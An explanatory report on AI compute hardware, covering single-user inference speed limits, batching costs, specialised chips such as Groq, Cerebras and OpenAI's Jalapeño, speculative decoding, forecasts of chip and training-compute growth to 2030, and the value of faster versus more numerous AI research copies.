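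| H100s | Reading the weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | none | 48 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 237 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 519 |

Going from eight chips to 64 only doubles the speed, as Amdahl's law predicts. If exchanges among 64 chips took 30 microseconds each, the speed would fall to 195 tokens a second, slower than with eight. Cerebras (2026), which makes very large chips, also describes a point beyond which adding GPUs slows down a single answer.

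Faster connections between chips don't necessarily help. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the time for a transfer as

A + N/B

where A is the fixed delay before the first bit arrives, N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the link. During training, N is large and bandwidth matters. When the chips are working on a single token, each transfer may contain only about 16 kilobytes, which an H100's links can carry in much less than a microsecond. Nearly all the time is then A, and doubling B saves almost nothing.

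### Why faster answers cost more

Once the chip has read some of the weights, it can use them for several users' tokens before reading the next ones. This is called batching, and it turns decode back into a multiplication of two matrices. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it also has to read a separate KV cache for each user.

If the eight H100s above serve users who each have an 8,000-token text, each user's cache takes 2.6 gigabytes, and the speeds are as follows.

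| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 232 |
| 32 | 136 | 4,360 |
| 200 | 42 | 8,410 |

With 200 users instead of one, each answer arrives at less than a fifth of the speed, but the machine produces 36 times as many tokens, so a token for the single user costs 36 times as much. Batches can't grow indefinitely, because the caches eventually fill the memory. Mixture-of-experts networks gain less from small batches, because different users' tokens often go to different experts, so the chip must read more weights.

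Tests of real systems show an even steeper trade-off. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) covers Nvidia's GB200 running the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. At its most efficient setting, the system processed 44,960 tokens a second per kilowatt, counting input and output together. At its fastest setting, it gave each user 535 tokens a second but processed only 427 tokens a second per kilowatt, about a hundredth as many. Efficiency fell by a similar factor on Nvidia's newer GB300 running two larger models.

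Customers pay much smaller premiums than this for a moderate increase in speed. *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price* (Zheng, 2026) gives OpenAI's August list prices for GPT-5.6 Sol: $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for standard service, and $8 and $40 for Fast mode. OpenAI advertises Fast mode as up to 2.5 times faster and targets more than 80 tokens a second. The price only doubles, probably because Fast mode uses somewhat smaller batches instead of giving each user a whole machine.

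Ordinary services are still not much faster than Erdil's estimate. NVIDIA reports that the most popular tools for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, now run at about 60 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that generates up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as Standard, which implies about 54 for Standard. Erdil's figure now describes the speed most users get better than it describes the limit of the hardware. Ordinary services remain slower because large batches are cheaper and many users don't need more speed.

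In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) take the success of fast modes as evidence that customers will pay extra for speed, which could mean higher profit margins. This gives companies a reason to buy hardware designed for quick answers instead of maximum total output.

### Putting the weights next to the arithmetic

Most AI accelerators keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on separate chips beside the processor. The weights can instead be kept in SRAM, the kind of memory used for caches, which sits on the processor itself. SRAM is much faster but takes up far more space per byte.

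Groq built its chips around SRAM, and Nvidia obtained the technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chip in the resulting Groq 3 LPX system has about 500 megabytes of memory, while one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has 288 gigabytes. Just storing a model with 31 billion 8-bit weights therefore takes about 62 Groq chips. A full rack of 256 chips has a combined memory of 128 gigabytes and a combined bandwidth of 40 million gigabytes a second, about 12,000 times the bandwidth of one H100.

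By the formula above, that bandwidth would allow about 1.3 million tokens a second on the 31-billion-weight model. The fastest speed in an independent test is 3,431 tokens a second, or about 290 microseconds per token. At peak rates, the rack could read all the weights in less than a microsecond and do the arithmetic even faster. So most of the 290 microseconds must come from other delays, such as starting small operations and moving results between chips before the next step can begin.

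Groq's design reduces these delays by scheduling everything in advance. In most systems, two chips have to coordinate before a transfer, and other data may be using the same link. Groq's compiler (the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip) determines beforehand which clock cycle and link each piece of data will use. According to NVIDIA, a chip can then send data as soon as it is ready, without a request or confirmation. It can also send the first part of a result, as little as 320 bytes, while it calculates the rest. The delay between chips is 350 nanoseconds.

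To make the timing predictable, the designers left out the caches and branch prediction that CPUs rely on. A language model goes through the same layers for every token, so the compiler can schedule nearly all the work.

Cerebras avoids many of the connections between chips by making one processor from almost a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, with a bandwidth of 21 million gigabytes a second. Large models don't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers and passes each token's intermediate results from one wafer to the next. This requires far fewer exchanges than splitting every matrix, because a wafer sends results only after it has finished its layers.

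It also takes a lot of hardware. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, would need at least 20 wafers to handle texts of a million tokens. Serving 256 requests at once would take about 40 wafers, which would cost more than $20 million and use a megawatt of power. In Cerebras's earlier CS-3 system, each connection between wafers had a delay of 5 microseconds. At that rate, passing through 40 wafers would add about 0.2 milliseconds to every token, which alone would limit one user to about 5,000 tokens a second.

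### A faster clock after all

Higher speeds so far have come mainly from memory, scheduling and smaller batches, but Cerebras's newest system also has a faster clock. Xie and colleagues report that the CS-4, announced in August 2026, uses the same wafer design as the CS-3 at double the clock rate. The on-chip memory runs at the processor's speed, so its bandwidth also doubles, and they expect each user to get nearly twice as many tokens per second.

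Heat is still a problem. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) reports that the CS-4 supplies nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage, as expected from P = C·V²·f. To do this, Cerebras moved the power converters to within half a millimetre of the wafer and improved the water cooling. Xie and colleagues conclude that performance per watt improved only slightly at best. Better cooling can allow an increase like this, but repeating it every two years would require power to keep doubling too.

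Cerebras's figures also show that memory is no longer the main obstacle for its machines. The company advertises 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin but claims answers at most 30 times faster than on GPUs. The system can't use most of the extra bandwidth to speed up a single answer, because each layer still has to wait for the one before.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each pass through the model. It works because a transformer can check existing text in parallel.

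1. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model processes all the guesses in a single pass and works out what it would have written at each position.
3. The system keeps the guesses up to the first mistake, replaces that token with the large model's choice, and starts again from there.

If the large model always chooses its most likely token, the final text is what it would have written alone. If it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, a more careful rule for accepting guesses keeps those probabilities the same.

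Suppose the draft model guesses k tokens and each guess has an independent probability a of being right. On average, each pass of the large model then produces

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With four guesses and a at 80%, this is about 3.4. If making the guesses takes a fifth as long as one pass of the large model, and checking them doesn't lengthen the pass, the speed-up is about 2.8. With a at 40%, it falls to about 1.4, so the method works best on predictable text.

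Checking several tokens together takes more arithmetic but hardly any more time when the chip is waiting for memory. With a large batch, the arithmetic units are already busy, so the benefit is smaller. Some models use multi-token prediction, in which extra parts of the model predict several tokens ahead, so they don't need a separate draft model. NVIDIA proposes running the draft model on a Groq system and the large model on ordinary GPUs.

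Speculative decoding resembles the methods that train recurrent networks by guessing all the states at once. Both break up a long chain of steps with guesses that the system can check in parallel, and both lose their advantage when too many guesses are wrong.

### Speeds in 2026

The table gives some of the highest speeds for a single user from August 2026. Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip of its own.

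| System | Model | Length of text (tokens) | Tokens per second | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 100,000 | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 10,000 | 3,382 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | up to 750 | Cerebras and OpenAI |
| Jalapeño | GPT-OSS 120B | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 1,459 | OpenAI |
| Jalapeño | DeepSeek R1 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 700 | OpenAI |
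| Jalapeño | Kimi K2.5 | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 694 | OpenAI |

The Groq result is the only one here from an independent benchmarking company, but the conditions were favourable. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests to a private service, one after another, so the system never shared its time between users. The next-fastest service gave 870 tokens a second, but it was a public one shared with other customers. Gemma is also small enough to fit in one rack, so the test doesn't show how fast the system would run a model with a trillion weights. On stage, Nvidia showed a speed of 10,996 tokens a second, which its presenter described as self-reported.

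The Cerebras figure matters because GPT-5.6 Sol is a large commercial model, while earlier high speeds mostly came from smaller ones. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes a coding model that ran at more than 1,000 tokens a second on the same kind of wafer, but that model was smaller than OpenAI's main models. Cerebras states that Sol has the same weights and numerical precision on its hardware as on OpenAI's standard service. The 750 figure is a maximum, and in August only a limited group of customers could use the model on Cerebras hardware.

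Jalapeño keeps its weights in HBM, as GPUs do. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, the chip can read about 15,400 gigabytes a second, and each group of cores has quick access to its own part of the memory. A separate network keeps the cores synchronised. OpenAI's fastest results for Nvidia's systems on the same three models were 535, 169 and 182 tokens a second, so Jalapeño was 2.7 to 4.1 times faster.

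When each system runs at its most efficient setting, Jalapeño processes 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt as Nvidia's systems. OpenAI also reports a figure of 54 to 104 times, which is misleading on its own because it uses the top speed of the Nvidia systems, where they are least efficient. TechRadar reports that these tests didn't use speculative decoding or multi-token prediction, and that the efficiency advantage falls to about 1.5 times against a GB300 with multi-token prediction. OpenAI published no comparison with Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation.

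OpenAI's results had some outside scrutiny. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the company invited the three to its laboratories to run their own benchmark on the chip. But few people can use the chip yet, since OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026 and expand it in 2027. It also isn't meant for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

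Ordinary GPUs may be catching up with specialised chips through better software. Xie and colleagues expected Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs to reach at most 200 tokens a second for one user on leading models, and about 100 in practice. But Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a test in which Blackwell GPUs generated 334 tokens a second for one user on the model GLM 5.2. gmagazine reports that Xiaomi, working with a group called TileRT, claims to have run a trillion-weight model at more than 1,000 tokens a second on commodity GPUs. If independent tests confirm this, much of the gap between GPUs and specialised chips comes from how programmers have used the GPUs.

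When a model generates text faster, the whole task speeds up by less. Cerebras found that its version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times faster than the standard service, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, 6.9 times faster. If the model ran 14 times faster, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks was spent on steps that didn't speed up, such as running software tools. Even a model that wrote instantly would then finish those tasks only about nine times faster than the standard service.

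## How long can parallel hardware keep improving?

Training compute kept growing after clock rates plateaued, but parallel hardware has limits too. Tim Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPUs have already stopped improving in any way that matters. He developed widely used methods for storing neural networks in short number formats, which were one of the main sources of past gains.

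### The case for a slowdown

Dettmers argues that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that chipmakers have since added features that each give a one-time gain. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, circuits that move blocks of data without occupying the arithmetic units, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. (His dates are loose, since Nvidia's V100 already had tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory in 2017.) Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave only a single bit. Dettmers doubts that even these would help, because he thinks current chips already use the best formats and any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

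He also argues that moving data limits what a chip can do. Arithmetic gets more efficient as transistors shrink, but data still has to travel across the chip. A processor's larger caches use the same kind of memory as its smallest one, yet they are slower because the data is further from the arithmetic units. Designers could build a chip with a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 times the H100's in 16-bit arithmetic, but memory couldn't supply data fast enough for the chip to be useful.

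Under scaling laws, each further improvement of the same size takes several times more compute. While chips improved exponentially, they supplied much of the extra compute. If they stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially instead. Dettmers therefore expected scaling to become physically infeasible within one or two years. He thought better design of whole racks and data centres could still help, but only until 2026 or 2027.

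Chau and Constantin reached a similar view by looking at transistors in their 2023 essay for Asterisk. They report that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen to a level last seen around 2005. They expected chipmakers to reach two physical limits by about 2030. The first is that heat can randomly switch a silicon transistor on and off once its gate is only 4 to 5 nanometres long. (The "3-nanometre" label on recent chips is a product name, and their gates are several times longer.) The second comes from drawing circuits with ultraviolet light, which can't produce details much finer than its wavelength. X-rays have a shorter wavelength, but they knock electrons loose, which blurs the pattern. The head of the industry's planning body expected chipmakers to reach the limits of drawing with light around 2029. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road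 to AGI*, notes that the time between manufacturing generations is already increasing.

Chau and Constantin worried more about memory. Over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold, while the bandwidth of ordinary main memory had grown only 30-fold, or about threefold every seven years. They calculated that if training runs couldn't be made much longer and memory remained the bottleneck, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, with GPT-5 arriving in 2040.

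Adding parallel work to a chip doesn't remove this bottleneck. As Hennessy puts it, massive parallelism hides memory latency but not bandwidth limits. Suppose each fetch takes 300 cycles and gives a group of threads 10 cycles of work. With about 30 groups taking turns, the arithmetic units stay busy. But if those groups together request more bytes per second than the memory can deliver, adding another group only lengthens the queue of memory requests.

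### Idle arithmetic and physical room

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later that developers waste most of their hardware (summarised in Together AI's *Research POV*, 2025). He estimated that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic, and that running models often uses less than 10%. He also pointed out that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to affect results.

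Raising utilisation from 20% to 60%, about the best that Chau and Constantin report for Nvidia's A100, would triple the useful computing without any new chips and save a lot of money. But at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that equals only about eight months of growth, and developers can make this gain only once, like the gains on Dettmers's list.

Fu's figure for running models is harder to turn into spare capacity. Most of a GPU's arithmetic units sit idle while a model generates an answer because they are waiting for data from memory. Better programs can do more computation per byte by using larger batches or speculative decoding, but they can't put all the idle units to use. In PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 debate between Fu and Dettmers, both recommended using AI agents to speed up this programming work. Fu has found that current models help write fast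 GPU programs when an expert guides them.

Transistors also have room to improve before they reach physical limits. Veedrac's LessWrong essay on Moore's law and AI argued that they have much more room than most people assume. A rough calculation shows how much improvement in energy efficiency physics alone would allow. An H100 draws 700 watts and does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 0.7 picojoules. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is called Landauer's limit. If one operation involves about a thousand bit erasures, the H100 uses more than 200,000 times the minimum.

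No ordinary transistor can come close to that minimum, because it needs a margin against random errors and has to charge the wires around it. But chipmakers can still improve chips without shortening the gates. Chau and Constantin describe stacking one transistor on another, which can double density, and say Intel hopes for a tenfold improvement by 2030 from new materials. They expected single-purpose chips to provide up to another tenfold improvement. However, stacked layers share one surface for cooling, so a taller chip runs into the same heat problem that ended the rise in clock rates unless its transistors also use less energy. New materials and optical switches might avoid this problem, but Chau and Constantin considered most of them to be at an early stage of development.

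The forecast about memory has already failed. Chau and Constantin's limit for 2030 was a training run about three times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from December 2025 that the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, so in three months it could do a single run more than 60 times as large. The forecast was one scenario among several, and Chau and Constantin described ways around the limit. One was FlashAttention, a program that calculates attention with fewer memory reads and writes and tripled the training speed of GPT-2.

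Their calculation also applies the growth rate of one memory system to a whole cluster. Each added GPU has its own memory, so total bandwidth grows with the number of chips. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, to 70 million terabytes a second.

Bandwidth per chip has also improved faster than they expected. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, and Cerebras's comparison implies about 21,000 for Nvidia's Rubin. That is a sixfold gain in about four years, when the older trend would have only doubled it. Chipmakers achieved this by using more and better high-bandwidth memory, so the memory bottleneck has made growth more expensive but hasn't stopped it. Memory made up about half the production cost of Nvidia's B200, according to Epoch AI, and by May 2026 it was nearly two-thirds of the component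 cost of AI chips in general.

### How earlier forecasts did

The best-known long-range forecasts of computing power didn't depend on clock rates. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in January 2025 for $1,999, peaks at about 105 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, so Moravec was right if each FLOP counts as an instruction. But his forecast came true only for work that runs in parallel. The eight-core Intel processor from 2021 that Hennessy and colleagues list can do at most 89,600 MIPS, about a thousandth of his figure.

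Ray Kurzweil's prediction was less accurate than Moravec's. In 1999 he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020. Five years after that date, the RTX 5090 offers about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, nearly 400 times less. Most of the difference comes from his estimate of the brain's computing power, which was 200 times Moravec's. He also expected the growth rate to keep rising, and it hasn't. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the price of computation fell by a factor of hundreds of billions in about 60 years from 1940, which means performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The rate since 2023 is almost the same.

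These two forecasts show that the price of arithmetic can follow a steady trend while the underlying technology changes, as it did when gains began to come from parallel chips instead of faster clocks. The forecasts are weak evidence about AI's abilities, since gaming cards reached Moravec's figure on schedule without becoming as intelligent as a person.

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had measured. At that rate, by about 2026 a single training run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. They also pointed to the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many of them.

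They were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times more than the current trend suggests. But their argument did not rule out slower exponential growth, and training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, which was still affordable.

### Where the trends stand

The table gives recent growth rates for single chips, machines and all the AI chips in the world. The first four come from Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, which collected them from other researchers. The last two come from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026).

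| What grew | Growth per year | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, machine-learning chips in general | 1.36 times | long-run record, published October 2024 |
| Peak 16-bit speed, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs | 1.62 times | long-run record, published January 2026 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 2023 to August 2026 |
| Performance per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 1.34 times | 2019 to 2025 |
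| Total capacity of all AI chips | 3.3 times | 2022 to January 2026 |
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 2024 to October 2026 |

These rates are hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that GPUs peaked in 2018. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then jumped when companies switched to Blackwell chips, which fits his view that progress comes from a series of one-off gains. Whether the trend continues depends on how often engineers can find more of these gains.

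Prices are also an imperfect measure of technology. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of such chips in the tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000, a buyer would pay about three times the production cost. Some of the difference pays for design and software, but stronger competition could make computing cheaper for years without any technical progress. Rising profit margins can also hide technical progress by keeping prices up.

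Energy efficiency improves more slowly than price, by a factor of 1.34 a year, which doubles it in about two years and four months. GPUs also account for only about 40% of the power that an AI data centre uses, according to Epoch AI. If new GPUs did the same work with half the energy and nothing else changed, the data centre's consumption would fall by only 20%.

Growth in total capacity has slowed from a very high rate. As long as the capacity of new chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the total can't grow faster than that for long, because new chips soon make up most of it. Even at that rate, the capacity added each year would be 39 times as large after four years.

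Hardware also explains only a small part of the fall in AI prices. Tom's Hardware reports an Epoch AI estimate that the price of answering a difficult science question to a fixed standard has been falling 13-fold each year. Hardware performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, which accounts for about 16% of that decline on a logarithmic scale. Better models, better programs and lower margins must explain the rest. The estimate comes from one benchmark and covers only the years since 2023, but it suggests that prices would keep falling for some time even if chips stopped improving.

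### Why inference capacity grew faster than arithmetic

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. The chips' combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6, but their capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1).

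The larger number comes from an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. As the Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request already has 262,000 tokens of text in memory and adds only about 1,000 more. This workload resembles that of an agent that keeps returning to a long history of files, instructions and earlier results.

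For this kind of work, memory matters more than peak arithmetic. For the 80-layer model in the earlier example, the cache for 262,000 tokens occupies 86 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a GB300 has 288. If the weights take up 20 gigabytes on each chip, the H200 has room for one text of this length and the GB300 for three. The GB300 can therefore serve three times as many users with about twice the memory, before counting its higher bandwidth. Real systems can split a cache among chips, so capacity rises more smoothly with memory, but the chips then have to exchange more data.

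Shorter number formats and faster links add to the advantage. In Li's index, one GB300 counts as eight H200s, a much larger difference than in 8-bit arithmetic. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak arithmetic. Per unit of peak arithmetic, they had about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as other chips. The index grew faster than arithmetic mainly because Blackwell gained so much market share in a single year.

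A direct test suggests that specifications can understate how much a new chip improves. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Blackwell systems running the large model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the GB200 and costs 1.2 times as much to run. Arithmetic speed alone would therefore make its performance per dollar at most 1.25 times as high, but the best measured result was 2.31 times as high. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the GB300's larger memory, which let it spread the work across its chips in a way that didn't fit on the GB200.

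The 4.6-fold figure is an estimate of what the hardware could do. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. The 90% interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold, but not about whether the index's task is typical. Users with short questions and answers would see a smaller gain.

Growth at this rate probably won't last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth in the total. The next generation also looks like a smaller improvement. By the same index, Nvidia's coming VR200 has 2.2 times the capacity per chip of the GB300, which has eight times that of the H200.

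### What limits the number of chips

If chips improve more slowly, companies have to buy more of them. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each constraint on scaling would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
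| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

The latency wall would allow larger training runs than nearly all of these other limits. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chip production, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

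So far, chip production has been the more obvious problem. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory on a common base. Factories could have made more processors. But producers have expanded quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Because newer TPUs are faster, the computing power it shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents.

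Epoch AI later judged that power had been less of an obstacle than many expected. In a 2024 study, it put North America's AI data centres at 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and forecast about 30 gigawatts in the US by 2030. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. The regional and global figures can't be compared exactly, but they are consistent with growth at least as fast as forecast. Epoch AI says developers can finish a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less.

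Plans are still far ahead of construction. OpenAI's Stargate project is supposed to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026. Its largest sites will also have to compete with paid services for chips. Emberson and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Money may become the hardest limit. Epoch AI reports that the hardware cost and power needs of leading AI supercomputers have both doubled about every year. Developers have kept expanding partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI computing in 2025, so they could grow faster than the total for a while. If global capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and theirs grows 5-fold, their share would double annually,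 rising from 25% to 100% in two years. Well before then, their growth would have to slow to the global rate. Epoch AI's Josh You argues that scaling beyond this point would require an economic transformation.

### Is the 2030 projection on track?

If the largest training run in late 2026 uses about 10²⁷ FLOP, in line with the recent trend, training compute must grow another 200-fold to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To get there by the end of 2030, it must grow 3.8 times a year, a little less than the rate of recent years.

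The supply of chips looks sufficient for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The world's stock of AI chips was 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. At recent growth rates, it would reach about 30 million by late 2026, with sales of roughly 25 million a year. If sales then stopped growing, the stock would reach about 130 million by the end of 2030, ignoring any chips that wear out. Completing the run in nine months, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would take about 21 million H100 equivalents. One developer would have to devote about a sixth of the world's AI chips to a single run, which is a large share but physically possible.

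Power is closer to the limit. Epoch AI based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 27 megawatts for 72 days. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts at the same efficiency and length. Epoch AI expected 8-bit arithmetic to halve this, a run three times as long to divide it by three, and more efficient chips to divide it by four, which leaves about 6 gigawatts. If chip efficiency had stopped improving in 2024, the run would need over 22 gigawatts. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the best-supplied US company could gather 8 gigawatts for one run in 2030, spread over several sites.

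Better chips have a similar effect on cost. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of a GB200 at $2.21 an hour. At a peak of about 2,500 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 56 billion chip-hours and cost about $120 billion. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49 times a year, the same run would cost about $25 billion four years later. Anthropic's total spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year, so a company of that size could conceivably pay for the cheaper run but not the more expensive one. The final run is also only part of the total cost, since experiments usually take more computing than final runs.

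### If chips stop improving, or buyers stop adding more

Since 2018, the number of chips in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.69 a year, the peak speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of a run by 1.53. If runs reach their economic limit of about nine months in 2027, growth can then come only from more chips and faster chips. The table multiplies the rates that remain in each case.

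| What keeps growing | Growth per year while runs lengthen | Growth per year afterwards | Years to grow 200-fold at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and speed of chips | 3.65 times | 2.38 times | 6 |
| Number of chips only | 2.59 times | 1.69 times | 10 |
| Speed of chips only | 2.16 times | 1.41 times | 15 |

A halt in purchases would therefore slow the growth of training compute more than a halt in chip improvement would, though neither would stop it. Even if purchases and chip improvement both continued at these rates, growth would slow once runs stopped getting longer, and the largest run of late 2030 would use about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a sixth of Epoch AI's projection.

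Developers can make up the difference by adding chips faster than they did after 2018, and recently they have. Since August 2024, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. If training runs grew at that rate, they would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by late 2030, even if they didn't last any longer. If chips stopped improving, the number of chips in a run would have to grow by a factor of 3.8 a year to reach the full projection, compared with about 2.7 if chips kept getting 1.41 times faster each year.

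The two kinds of growth depend on each other. A chip that needs half the energy lets a company run twice as many at the same site, and a cheaper one lets it buy more with the same budget. Recent chips have also become faster partly by combining more silicon and memory in each package. That counts as better chips in the table, but it uses more of the packaging and memory that limited how many chips the industry could make in 2025.

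## When AI does research, are faster systems worth more than more copies?

A company that has trained a model can use the same chips to run many slow copies of it or fewer fast ones. If the copies answer separate customers' questions, the company mainly cares about the total number of tokens they produce. Speed matters more in research, because the result of one experiment often determines what to try next. If each stage of a one-year project depends on the last, a researcher who works ten times as fast can finish it in about five weeks, but ten researchers working at normal speed can't.

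Forecasters of automated AI research therefore treat speed and number separately. A simple formula is

research output ∝ s·n^λ

where s is the speed of each copy, n is the number of copies and λ is an exponent below 1. Doubling the speed doubles the output, but doubling the number multiplies it by only 2^λ. This loss in output per worker is the parallelisation penalty. (Forecasters often use the same name for λ itself, so a "penalty" of 0.1 is harsher than one of 0.7.)

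Suppose λ is 0.5. A company can run 1,000 copies at normal speed or 100 copies at ten times that speed, and both options generate the same number of tokens per second. The slow copies produce √1,000, or about 32, units of research, while the fast ones produce 10 × √100, or 100, units. In general, at fixed total throughput, making the copies k times faster multiplies output by k^(1−λ). A tenfold increase in speed therefore doubles output when λ is 0.7 and multiplies it by 5 when λ is 0.3.

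### How large is the penalty?

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why duplication helps less in research than in manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds nothing. Copies of one AI model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they have the same biases. But they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so automation could help large research teams work together much better than they do now.

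Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research. In online debates, forecasters have used 0.4 as a pessimistic value, which they recall from studies of software engineering. λ is hard to estimate from historical data because progress per researcher could fall as a field grows for several reasons. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, the remaining ideas may be harder to find, or the newest recruits may be less able. Copies of an AI don't get less able as their number grows, so the penalty for adding them may be smaller than human data suggest.

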